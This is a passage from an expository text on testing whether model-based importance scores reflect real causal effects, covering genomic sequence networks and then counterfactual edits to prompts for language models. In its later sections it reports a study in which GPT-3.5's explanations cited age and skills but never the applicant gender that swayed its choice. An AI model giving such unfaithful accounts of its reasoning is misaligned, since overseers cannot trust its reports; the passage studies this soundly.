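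The predictions agree with the experiment for two of five motifs in untreated cells and two of 11 in cells given dexamethasone. Always predicting a fall in the mark would have been right for three of the five and all 11. The numbers are small, and they provide little evidence that the network's predictions identify which of these motifs matter.

They aren't strong evidence against it either, because the experiment applied a different treatment. Let $Y(s,p)$ be the amount of the mark, where $s$ is 1 if the site is present and $p$ is 1 if the protein is present. Deleting the site changes the mark by

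$$Y(0,1)-Y(1,1),$$

while removing the protein changes it by

$$Y(1,0)-Y(1,1).$$

The two are equal only if $Y(0,1)=Y(1,0)$. This holds if the protein affects the region only through this site and the site matters only because this protein binds it. But the protein may bind many sites, and losing it can alter the rest of the cell.

The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the protein raises the mark by 0.3 at each of four sites and lowers it by 0.2 at a fifth, and that the sites' effects add up. Deleting the fifth site raises the mark by 0.2, but removing the protein lowers it by $4\times0.3-0.2=1.0$. Liang and colleagues propose a similar explanation for motif 3. The motif lies in a region with a lot of HDAC1, an enzyme that removes the mark and can act together with C/EBPβ.

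The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it at this site. The predictions were also for a different myeloma cell line from the one in the experiment, which AlphaGenome does not cover. Liang and colleagues treat agreement as strong evidence for a motif, yet write that disagreements "should not be viewed as false positives". If every disagreement can be attributed to the difference in treatment, the comparison cannot show that the network is wrong. They acknowledge that model errors are hard to detect in this setting and recommend editing individual sites, which would be a much better test.

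### Recent tests against reporter assays

*Massively parallel characterization of transcriptional regulatory elements* (2025) describes MPRALegNet, a network trained directly on reporter assays of 200-letter sequences in three human cell types. Its predictions for held-out sequences correlated with the measurements at about 0.83, close to the agreement between repeated measurements.

Its developers then asked whether the combined effect of two binding sites was larger or smaller than their separate effects would suggest. They estimated this interaction for many pairs, once from the measurements and once from the predictions, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.92. However, they used sequences that already contained the sites and adjusted statistically for other sites, instead of adding the sites to the same background sequences. A third feature that tended to accompany a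 pair could therefore distort both estimates in the same way, because an accurate network would reproduce the distortion in the measurements.

The single-letter changes are a fairer test because the experimenters made the edits themselves. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were lower:

| Regulatory DNA | MPRALegNet | Enformer |
|---|---|---|
| SORT1 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| PKLR | 0.65 | 0.83 |
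| LDLR | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| F9 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

MPRALegNet was trained on reporter assays and Enformer on natural genomes, but neither was consistently better. Training on the right kind of assay does not seem to be enough to predict the effects of small edits accurately. It may also matter that most of MPRALegNet's training sequences were natural fragments, in which patterns often occur together.

Another check used an experiment that had reduced the amounts of certain proteins in cells. The results supported MPRALegNet's motifs for four proteins but not for STAT1 and ATF4. The developers suggest that the reduction may have been too small or that related proteins did the same job. If related proteins did the same job, deleting the binding site might have a large effect even though reducing one protein did not.

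*Predicting dynamic expression patterns in budding yeast* (2025) uses a design closer to a global importance analysis. Its model, Shorkie, was trained on long stretches of yeast DNA, but the test set consists of 71,103 short reporter sequences, some with deliberately altered motifs. The researchers therefore inserted the reporter sequences upstream of genes in the model's input and averaged the predictions over genes. In one analysis they used 22 genes and 11 positions, or 242 combinations per sequence. Averaging prevents the surroundings of any one gene from determining the result. But the experiment measured the sequences in a reporter construct, so the average prediction and the measurement still refer to different backgrounds.

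### Deep Mendelian Randomization

A sequence model that predicts several measurements at once also raises the causal question of whether one measurement affects another. For example, the binding of the protein Sox2 to DNA may help another protein, Nanog, to bind nearby. Malina, Cizin and Knowles (2022), in *Deep mendelian randomization*, tried to answer such questions by mutating a network's input.

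Ordinary Mendelian randomisation uses natural genetic variants to study the effects of traits that nobody can easily randomise. If a variant changes the amount of a protein in the blood and affects a disease only through that protein, the variant's effect on the disease reveals the protein's effect. For a variant $Z$, an exposure $X$ and an outcome $Y$, the simplest estimate is

$$\hat\beta_{X\to Y}=\frac{\text{effect of }Z\text{ on }Y}{\text{effect of }Z\text{ on }X}.$$

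The variant has to change the exposure, be independent of any unobserved confounders, and affect the outcome only through the exposure. The estimate also requires the relationships to be linear.

Malina and colleagues used every possible single-letter mutation of a sequence in place of natural variants, and a network's predictions in place of measurements. If a mutation lowers predicted Sox2 binding by 0.5 and predicted Nanog binding by 0.2, the estimated effect of Sox2 on Nanog is $0.2/0.5=0.4$. Their method keeps the mutations that clearly change the exposure (here, Sox2 binding), combines them into one estimate for each sequence, and averages over sequences.

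The most doubtful assumption is that the mutation affects the outcome only through the exposure. If the mutation also damages Nanog's own binding site and lowers Nanog's binding by another 0.3, the estimate is $0.5/0.5=1.0$ instead of 0.4. To reduce this problem, Malina and colleagues used MR-Egger, which allows such direct effects if their size is unrelated to how strongly the mutations affect the exposure. That condition could easily fail for DNA, because mutations in the middle of two overlapping sites may affect both proteins strongly.

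The method was tested on simulated data with known true effects, using 50 simulations of each of four scenarios, with and without hidden confounders. In three scenarios, the estimated average effects closely tracked the true ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 or 0.98. When a hidden protein and a cause outside the sequence were both present, the $R^2$ fell to 0.78, and a simple average of the ratios did better, at 0.96. The 95% confidence intervals for individual sequences were too narrow and contained the true effect only 81% to 87% of the time.

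These results are encouraging, but the simulation avoided the problem of motifs that usually occur together in a genome, because it placed each protein's motif in random sequences independently of the others.

Malina and colleagues trained five copies of BPNet, a network that predicts the binding of the proteins Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, on real data. Their estimates suggested that Sox2 and Oct4 increase each other's binding and that both increase the binding of Nanog. The original BPNet study had already proposed these relationships, but it analysed the same kind of network trained on the same data. The agreement therefore shows that two methods of analysis give similar results, but doesn't independently test what happens in cells. Malina and colleagues also estimated that Sox2 affects Klf4 more than Klf4 affects Sox2, and suggested this as a hypothesis for future experiments.

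### Anecdotes and systematic evaluation

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers in genomics usually judge interpretability methods by a few favourable examples. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025, and checked a random 100 by hand, with 98% agreement. They found that 86% of the papers used only one interpretability method, nearly half relied on visual inspection to judge the results, and most reported only one to three successes. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments to check the method's findings. The search covered proteins and gene expression as well as DNA, so these percentages may not hold for sequence models alone.

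Researchers applied five attribution methods to three large DNA models trained to predict where proteins bind. The methods often disagreed about which DNA letters were important, and even the two most similar methods had an average rank correlation of only 0.37. The researchers also compared the most important stretch of each sequence with the known binding site. In one of the models, the typical overlap was more than half for CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, but close to zero for SP1, whose motif is rich in G and C, and TBP, whose motif is rich in A and T. Even with such low overlap, someone could have found a convincing example for almost any of the proteins.

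The audit did not include global importance analysis, and its results do not apply directly to that method. Attribution methods can disagree because they define importance differently, whereas a global importance score is the average effect of a specified edit. But researchers often use attributions to choose which patterns to embed, and they can select favourable examples of global importance just as easily.

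Zhou and colleagues propose three levels of standards, modelled on clinical trials and ordered from cheapest to most expensive. At the first level, researchers use at least three methods, include negative controls such as shuffled sequences, and report results for all the test sequences instead of selected examples. At the second, they check explanations against the model itself, for example by comparing the effect of removing important letters with that of removing random ones. At the third, they test predictions in the laboratory. They sample targets randomly across the whole range of scores, register them before the experiment, and report the failures.

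Sampling across the whole range is particularly useful for importance scores. Suppose a researcher has scores for 500 motifs but can test only 30. Testing the top 30 can reveal false positives, but not low-scoring motifs that matter. Testing ten from each third of the ranking can reveal both, and the wider range of predictions makes the slope $b$ easier to estimate.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that laboratory tests alone are not enough, because they are expensive and researchers tend to test only their most confident predictions. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a few selected experiments. But computational checks can't replace laboratory tests for claims about real effects, because an explanation can pass every test of whether it matches the network even when the network has learned the wrong cause. Nagai and colleagues similarly want data from deliberate changes to DNA to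 become central to developing and assessing these models.

### From one assay to another

If predicted and measured effects match in a reporter assay, the network has probably learned how the edit affects that reporter, in that cell type and in similar backgrounds. Another assay may give a different answer even when both measurements are correct. *Massively parallel reporter assay reveals promoter-, position-, and strand-specific effects* (Bose, Tovar and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,305 human sequences in different arrangements and found that the results depended on the reporter's promoter and on the sequence's position and orientation. The paper warns that testing only one arrangement, as is usual, may miss some effects.

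An enhancer's effect in a reporter assay can differ greatly from its effect in the genome. In *Segmentally Duplicated Regulatory Elements Undergo Human-Specific Rewiring* (2026), an enhancer of the gene PIF1 was more than eight times as active as negative controls in a reporter assay. Silencing it in the genome lowered PIF1's expression by only 20%. It also lowered another gene's expression by 20%, which the reporter assay could not have shown. The two results are compatible because the reporter assay measures what the enhancer can do next to a reporter, while silencing measures how much a gene depends on the enhancer when the rest of the genome is present.

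Reporter assays are also poor at showing why a gene is more active in one cell type than another. In the data used to train MPRALegNet, promoter activity in the assay correlated with the expression of the promoters' genes at about 0.55, but for differences between cell types the correlation was at most 0.11. A network could therefore predict the assay very well and still do little to explain why a gene is active in liver cells but not in blood cells.

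A score's agreement with experiments in cells can extend to whole animals for some tissues but not others. *Massively parallel reporter assays and mouse transgenic assays* (2025) compared reporter activity in neurons with the activity of longer, overlapping sequences in mice. The two were positively related for nearly all the neural tissues but negatively related for the heart and face. A score that matched reporter activity in neurons would thus be reasonable evidence about activity in the brain, but a poor guide to activity in the heart.

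## Applying the method to text and language models

In 2019, Koo and Ploenzke described the use of global importance analysis in language and computer vision as "currently limited", because synthesising such data systematically was not straightforward. Unlike a random string of RNA letters, which is still an RNA sequence, a random string of words does not form a medical question.

Large language models can now write realistic text, which removes part of this obstacle. They are also sequence models, where the input is a prompt (the text a user gives the model) and the outcome is some property of the answer, such as which option the model picks. Inserting a particular adjective into a prompt is as precise an edit as embedding UGCAUG. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measures how 100 randomly chosen adjectives affect the performance of five language models, and finds that a few have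 a disproportionate influence.

Usually, though, researchers want the effect of a meaning, such as an angry tone, a patient's gender or a diagnosis. A meaning has no fixed wording or position in the text. Changing a patient's gender means changing "man", every "he" and "his", and perhaps a pregnancy or a prostate condition. Rewriting an angry complaint politely will probably also make it longer and more formal. One edit can therefore change several features, any of which may affect the model's answer.

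### Randomising whole texts

Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, analyse this problem for experiments in which people read texts such as political advertisements. A latent treatment is a feature that researchers can change only by changing the text, for example whether an advertisement attacks an opponent. Let $Z$ be 1 if a text has the feature and 0 otherwise, and let $B$ stand for all its other features that affect the response. The average treatment effect of the feature is

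$$\text{ATE}=\sum_b \bigl(E[Y(1,b)]-E[Y(0,b)]\bigr)\Pr(B=b),$$

where $Y(z,b)$ is the response to a text with $Z=z$ and $B=b$.

If an experimenter assigns texts to readers at random, the readers of each text are comparable, so the experiment identifies the effect of reading one text instead of another. But texts with the feature may still differ from the rest in $B$. Fong and Grimmer explain that researchers must also assume that the unmeasured features are unrelated to the feature or have no effect on the response before they can attribute a difference in means to it.

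Suppose a language model recommends job applicants for an interview with these probabilities:

| Applicant | Two years' experience | Ten years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Woman | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In a collection of real applications, half are from women, and 80% of the women but only 20% of the men have two years' experience. The average probability is $0.8\times0.50+0.2\times0.80=0.56$ for women and $0.2\times0.40+0.8\times0.80=0.72$ for men. The model never penalises women at equal experience, although the difference of $-0.16$ between these averages suggests that it does. The average effect of describing the applicant as a woman is $0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0=+0.05$.

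A language model can read every application, so nobody has to assign texts to readers, and differences between readers cannot distort the result. The misleading $-0.16$ remains because it comes from differences between the texts.

Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from two political science journals that used texts as treatments. In 66% of the 29 survey experiments, an unmeasured feature might have accounted for the apparent effect of the measured one. Almost all (97%) also used a single text for each condition, and an effect found with one text carries over to others only if it does not depend on the text's other features. In their own experiment, on support for protesters in Hong Kong, they wrote many texts for each condition, which let them adjust for further features afterwards.

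### Templates with random slots

Conjoint experiments prevent the correlation between features by design. Respondents rate or choose between profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes the experimenter varies at random. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2013), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, connected this design to potential outcomes and proposed a new causal quantity, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it for a level $\ell$ of attribute $j$, relative to a reference level $\ell_0$. In symbols,

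$$\text{AMCE}=E_{A_{-j}}\left[\bar Y(\ell,A_{-j})-\bar Y(\ell_0,A_{-j})\right],$$

where $\bar Y$ is the mean potential outcome for a profile and $A_{-j}$ stands for the profile's other attributes, drawn from their joint distribution. These other attributes play the role of the background sequence. Unlike a global importance score, the AMCE sets the attribute explicitly in both terms, so it has no unedited control.

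To apply this to the hiring model, a researcher could write the template "The applicant is a [man/woman] with [two/ten] years of experience" and fill both slots at random. If the levels are equally likely, the model recommends women with an average probability of 0.65 and men with 0.60, so the AMCE of "woman" relative to "man" is 0.05. If 90% of the prompts use "two", the AMCE is 0.09, because it depends on the population of inputs, just as any importance score does.

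Filling the slots independently makes each attribute ignorable, but the researcher still has to assume that a slot changes only its own attribute. A first name meant to indicate gender may also suggest age, class or ethnicity, and randomising the other slots does not separate these from gender. The result may also depend on the template's wording. None of the five conjoint experiments that Fong and Grimmer reviewed had confounded features, but all five used only one text per condition. Using several templates would show whether the wording matters.

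Restrictions on the slots can change the meaning of an effect. *TCARD* (2026) describes an experiment with 15 optional prompt components, such as instructions. Every prompt contains exactly three of them, partly because too many instructions tend to confuse the model. Suppose each component raised accuracy by one percentage point and these effects added up. All prompts would then have the same accuracy, so comparing those with and without a given component would show no difference. Because the total is fixed at three, this comparison measures the effect of using one component in place of another, not the effect of adding a component.

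### Edits written by people

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started from real texts instead of templates. They asked crowdworkers to rewrite restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and everything else the same. This expanded 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers then labelled the aspects of each text and gave it an overall rating from one to five. In a simplified example, a review that praises the lobster and decor but complains about the waiter is rated 4. The rating drops to 2 if the review calls the lobster terrible, and to 3 if it doesn't mention the lobster.

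For a model $\mathcal N$ that predicts the rating, the effect of changing concept $C$ from $c$ to $c'$ in one review is

$$\mathcal N(x^{C=c'})-\mathcal N(x^{C=c}).$$

This is a local effect, and its average over reviews is the concept's global importance in that population.

Abraham and colleagues used these effects to test methods that try to estimate them without the edited texts. One such method compares the average prediction for reviews that praise the food with the average for different reviews that criticise it. If restaurants with good food also tend to have good service, part of the difference comes from the service, just as the $-0.16$ came from experience. Ignorability can therefore fail for this method, whereas it holds trivially for paired edits, as it does for background sequences.

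Most of the methods could not beat a simple baseline, which replaced the missing edit with another real review that appeared to have the right aspects. This is a good reason to make the edits when possible.

The ratings also show how the same edits affect human readers. If criticism of the food lowers the readers' rating by 2 and the model's by 1, the model underestimates the effect by half. This comparison is fairer than many laboratory tests of sequence models because the readers and the model rate the same texts.

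Without human ratings, a language model's answers show only how the model responds. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) evaluates whether language models can replace human participants in conjoint experiments, and *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) considers a similar substitution in randomised comparisons of two treatments. The second paper points out that random assignment and no interference hold by construction in the artificial sample. Avoiding interference requires a new conversation for each prompt, because a model's earlier answers in a conversation are part of its input. These conditions do not guarantee that people would respond as the model does.

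CEBaB's design is weakest on consistency, because the crowdworkers may have changed more than the intended aspect. The labels can show an accidental change to one of the other three aspects, but not a change in style or length. Diners wrote the original reviews and crowdworkers wrote the edits, so comparing an original with its edit may also capture the effect of changing the author. Comparing two edits of the same review, one describing the food as good and the other as bad, removes any difference from the original that both edits share.

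### Edits written by a language model

Human editing is slow and expensive. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o edit questions instead, then put the questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested whether the models' explanations mentioned the features that had influenced their answers.

In their first example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, who had different skills. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 responses. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender.

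In the main experiments, GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and rewrote the question with one concept removed or, for some questions, replaced by an alternative. The researchers collected 50 responses to each version. They measured a concept's effect on one question by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the answers to the edited and original versions:

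$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_y P(y\mid x')\ln\frac{P(y\mid x')}{P(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the original question, $x'$ the edited one and $y$ an answer. When a concept has several edited versions, they average over them. For the gender swap,

$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26}+0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74}=0.42.$$

The divergence is zero if the edit leaves the answers unchanged and positive otherwise. Effects in opposite directions therefore cannot cancel out when the divergence is averaged over questions, whereas they can in a global importance score. However, the average does not show which applicant the model prefers.

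For each question, Matton and colleagues correlated the concepts' effects with how often the explanations cited them. They call this correlation faithfulness. They calculated it for 30 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions:

| Model | Faithfulness on BBQ (90% interval) | Faithfulness on MedQA (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
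| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain, but individual questions revealed clear failures. One BBQ question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this could not be determined, and the two GPT models' explanations said the question was ambiguous. When GPT-4o removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous.

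Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which makes models cautious about questions that mention social identity. That is plausible, but the edit shows only that mentioning wealth changed the answer. Attributing the change to safety training would require comparing models with and without it.

### What else an edit changes

An edited question shows the effect of a patient's gender only if gender is all that changed. Matton and colleagues checked 50 edited questions from each dataset by hand and found errors in 6% of those from BBQ and 10% of those from MedQA. Some edits were incomplete, such as one in which GPT-4o removed the word "man" from a patient's description but left "he" in a later sentence. Others changed too much. When asked to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman, GPT-4o wrote about a White woman and a Black man, which also swapped their genders, so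 any effect of the edit could come from either race or gender.

They expect these errors to have little influence on the overall results. That is reasonable for an average over many concepts, although with samples of 50 the true error rates could be as high as about 17% and 22%. It is less reasonable for a single concept: if most of the errors occurred when GPT-4o edited race, the estimated effect of race could be far off despite a low overall error rate.

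Even a correct edit may also leave text that implies the deleted information. One MedQA question describes a young woman who "is noted to be anorexic", insists that she is overweight and refuses hospital meals. Deleting the diagnosis had little effect on any of the models, and Matton and colleagues suspect that the models could infer it from the other details. The result correctly estimates the effect of deleting the words, but not the effect of the diagnosis itself. Similarly, ablating one of two interchangeable binding sites can make that site look unimportant. Replacing a concept reduces this problem because the new text states a different value. Matton and colleagues also suggest editing several related concepts together.

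Whether a feature's effect should include the features that accompany it depends on the question. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) defines the isolated effect of a feature as its average effect when the rest of the language has the same distribution with and without it. *Text-Transport* (2023) estimates the natural effect, which includes the contribution of features that usually occur with it. Its example is optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism alone may be hard to interpret. The natural effect helps predict how people will respond to typical optimistic texts, but a researcher needs the isolated effect to find out whether a hiring model uses gender.

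Lin and colleagues estimate isolated effects from existing texts by adjusting for a numerical summary of the remaining language. They consider consistency the hardest assumption to satisfy, because any summary leaves something out. Fong and Grimmer would describe the same problem as confounding by unmeasured treatments. Lin and colleagues show that the resulting bias satisfies

$$|\text{bias}|\le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y C_D,$$

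where $\sigma$ is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the feature and the summary. The quantity $\nu$ grows when the summary nearly reveals whether a text has the feature. The analyst chooses $C_Y$ and $C_D$ to reflect how much the omitted language might explain.

A more detailed summary usually predicts the outcome better, which lowers $\sigma$, but it can raise $\nu$. For the average effect over all texts, $\nu$ is 2 if half of the texts with any given summary have the feature. If the share is always 1% or 99%, $\nu$ is about 10, so the limit on the bias is five times as high for the same $\sigma$. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also try to make causal inference from texts more reliable, using generative models such as large language models.

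A paired edit needs no such summary, but the researcher should still check it. People or another model can label the features that were supposed to stay the same, as the crowdworkers did for CEBaB. As a placebo, the researcher can also ask the editor to rephrase each text without changing its meaning, then measure how much the answers change. If rephrasing has as large an effect as changing the gender, the apparent effect of gender may come from the rewriting.

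### Sampled answers

A language model usually samples its answers, so the same prompt can receive different answers. As with dropout, the potential outcome is then the mean over many draws, and each local effect contains noise. Suppose a researcher has $N$ prompts, each with and without a feature, and draws $S$ independent answers to each version. The squared standard error of the average effect is

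$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{s_\tau^2}{N}+\frac{2\sigma_a^2}{NS},$$

where $s_\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true local effects between prompts and $\sigma_a$ is that of the answers to a single prompt. More draws reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both.

For a yes-or-no question with $s_\tau=0.2$ and $\sigma_a=0.5$, using 30 prompts and 50 answers to each version gives a standard error of 0.041. Unlimited answers to the same prompts would lower it only to 0.037. Spreading the same total of 3,000 answers over 1,500 prompts, with one answer to each version, would lower it to 0.019.

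To estimate an average effect, it is best to use many prompts and few draws per prompt, unless the edits are expensive. Matton and colleagues needed repeated draws because they wanted to estimate the effect on each question. Even with 50 answers to each version, the standard error for a single question in this example is 0.10.

Noise can easily look like an effect when there are very few draws. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removes one component of a prompt at a time, samples five answers and calculates the flip rate, the share that differ from the model's original behaviour. In one example, a model answered 1 to an arithmetic problem all five times. After the researchers removed the numbers it needed, one answer in five was different, a flip rate of 0.2. But if the model gave some other answer 10% of the time regardless of the prompt, five draws would still have a 41%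 chance of including at least one flip.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence has a similar problem. It cannot be negative, so noise tends to raise it. Two sets of 50 answers to the same yes-or-no question have an average divergence of about 0.02 when both answers are equally likely. Matton and colleagues reduce the noise with a hierarchical model, which assumes that concepts in the same category, such as symptoms, have effects of similar size. The model makes better use of limited data but may understate the effect of one influential concept in a category of mostly weak ones.

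Discarding some answers can also distort an effect. In the nursing example, the researchers dropped responses in which GPT-3.5 refused to choose and continued sampling until they had 100 clear choices. Suppose a model picks applicant A in 30% of its responses and B in 30%, and refuses in the other 40%. After an edit, it picks A in 30% and B in 10%, and refuses in 60%. Among the clear choices, A's share rises from 50% to 75%, even though the model picks A as often as before. Counting refusals as a separate answer avoids this mistake.
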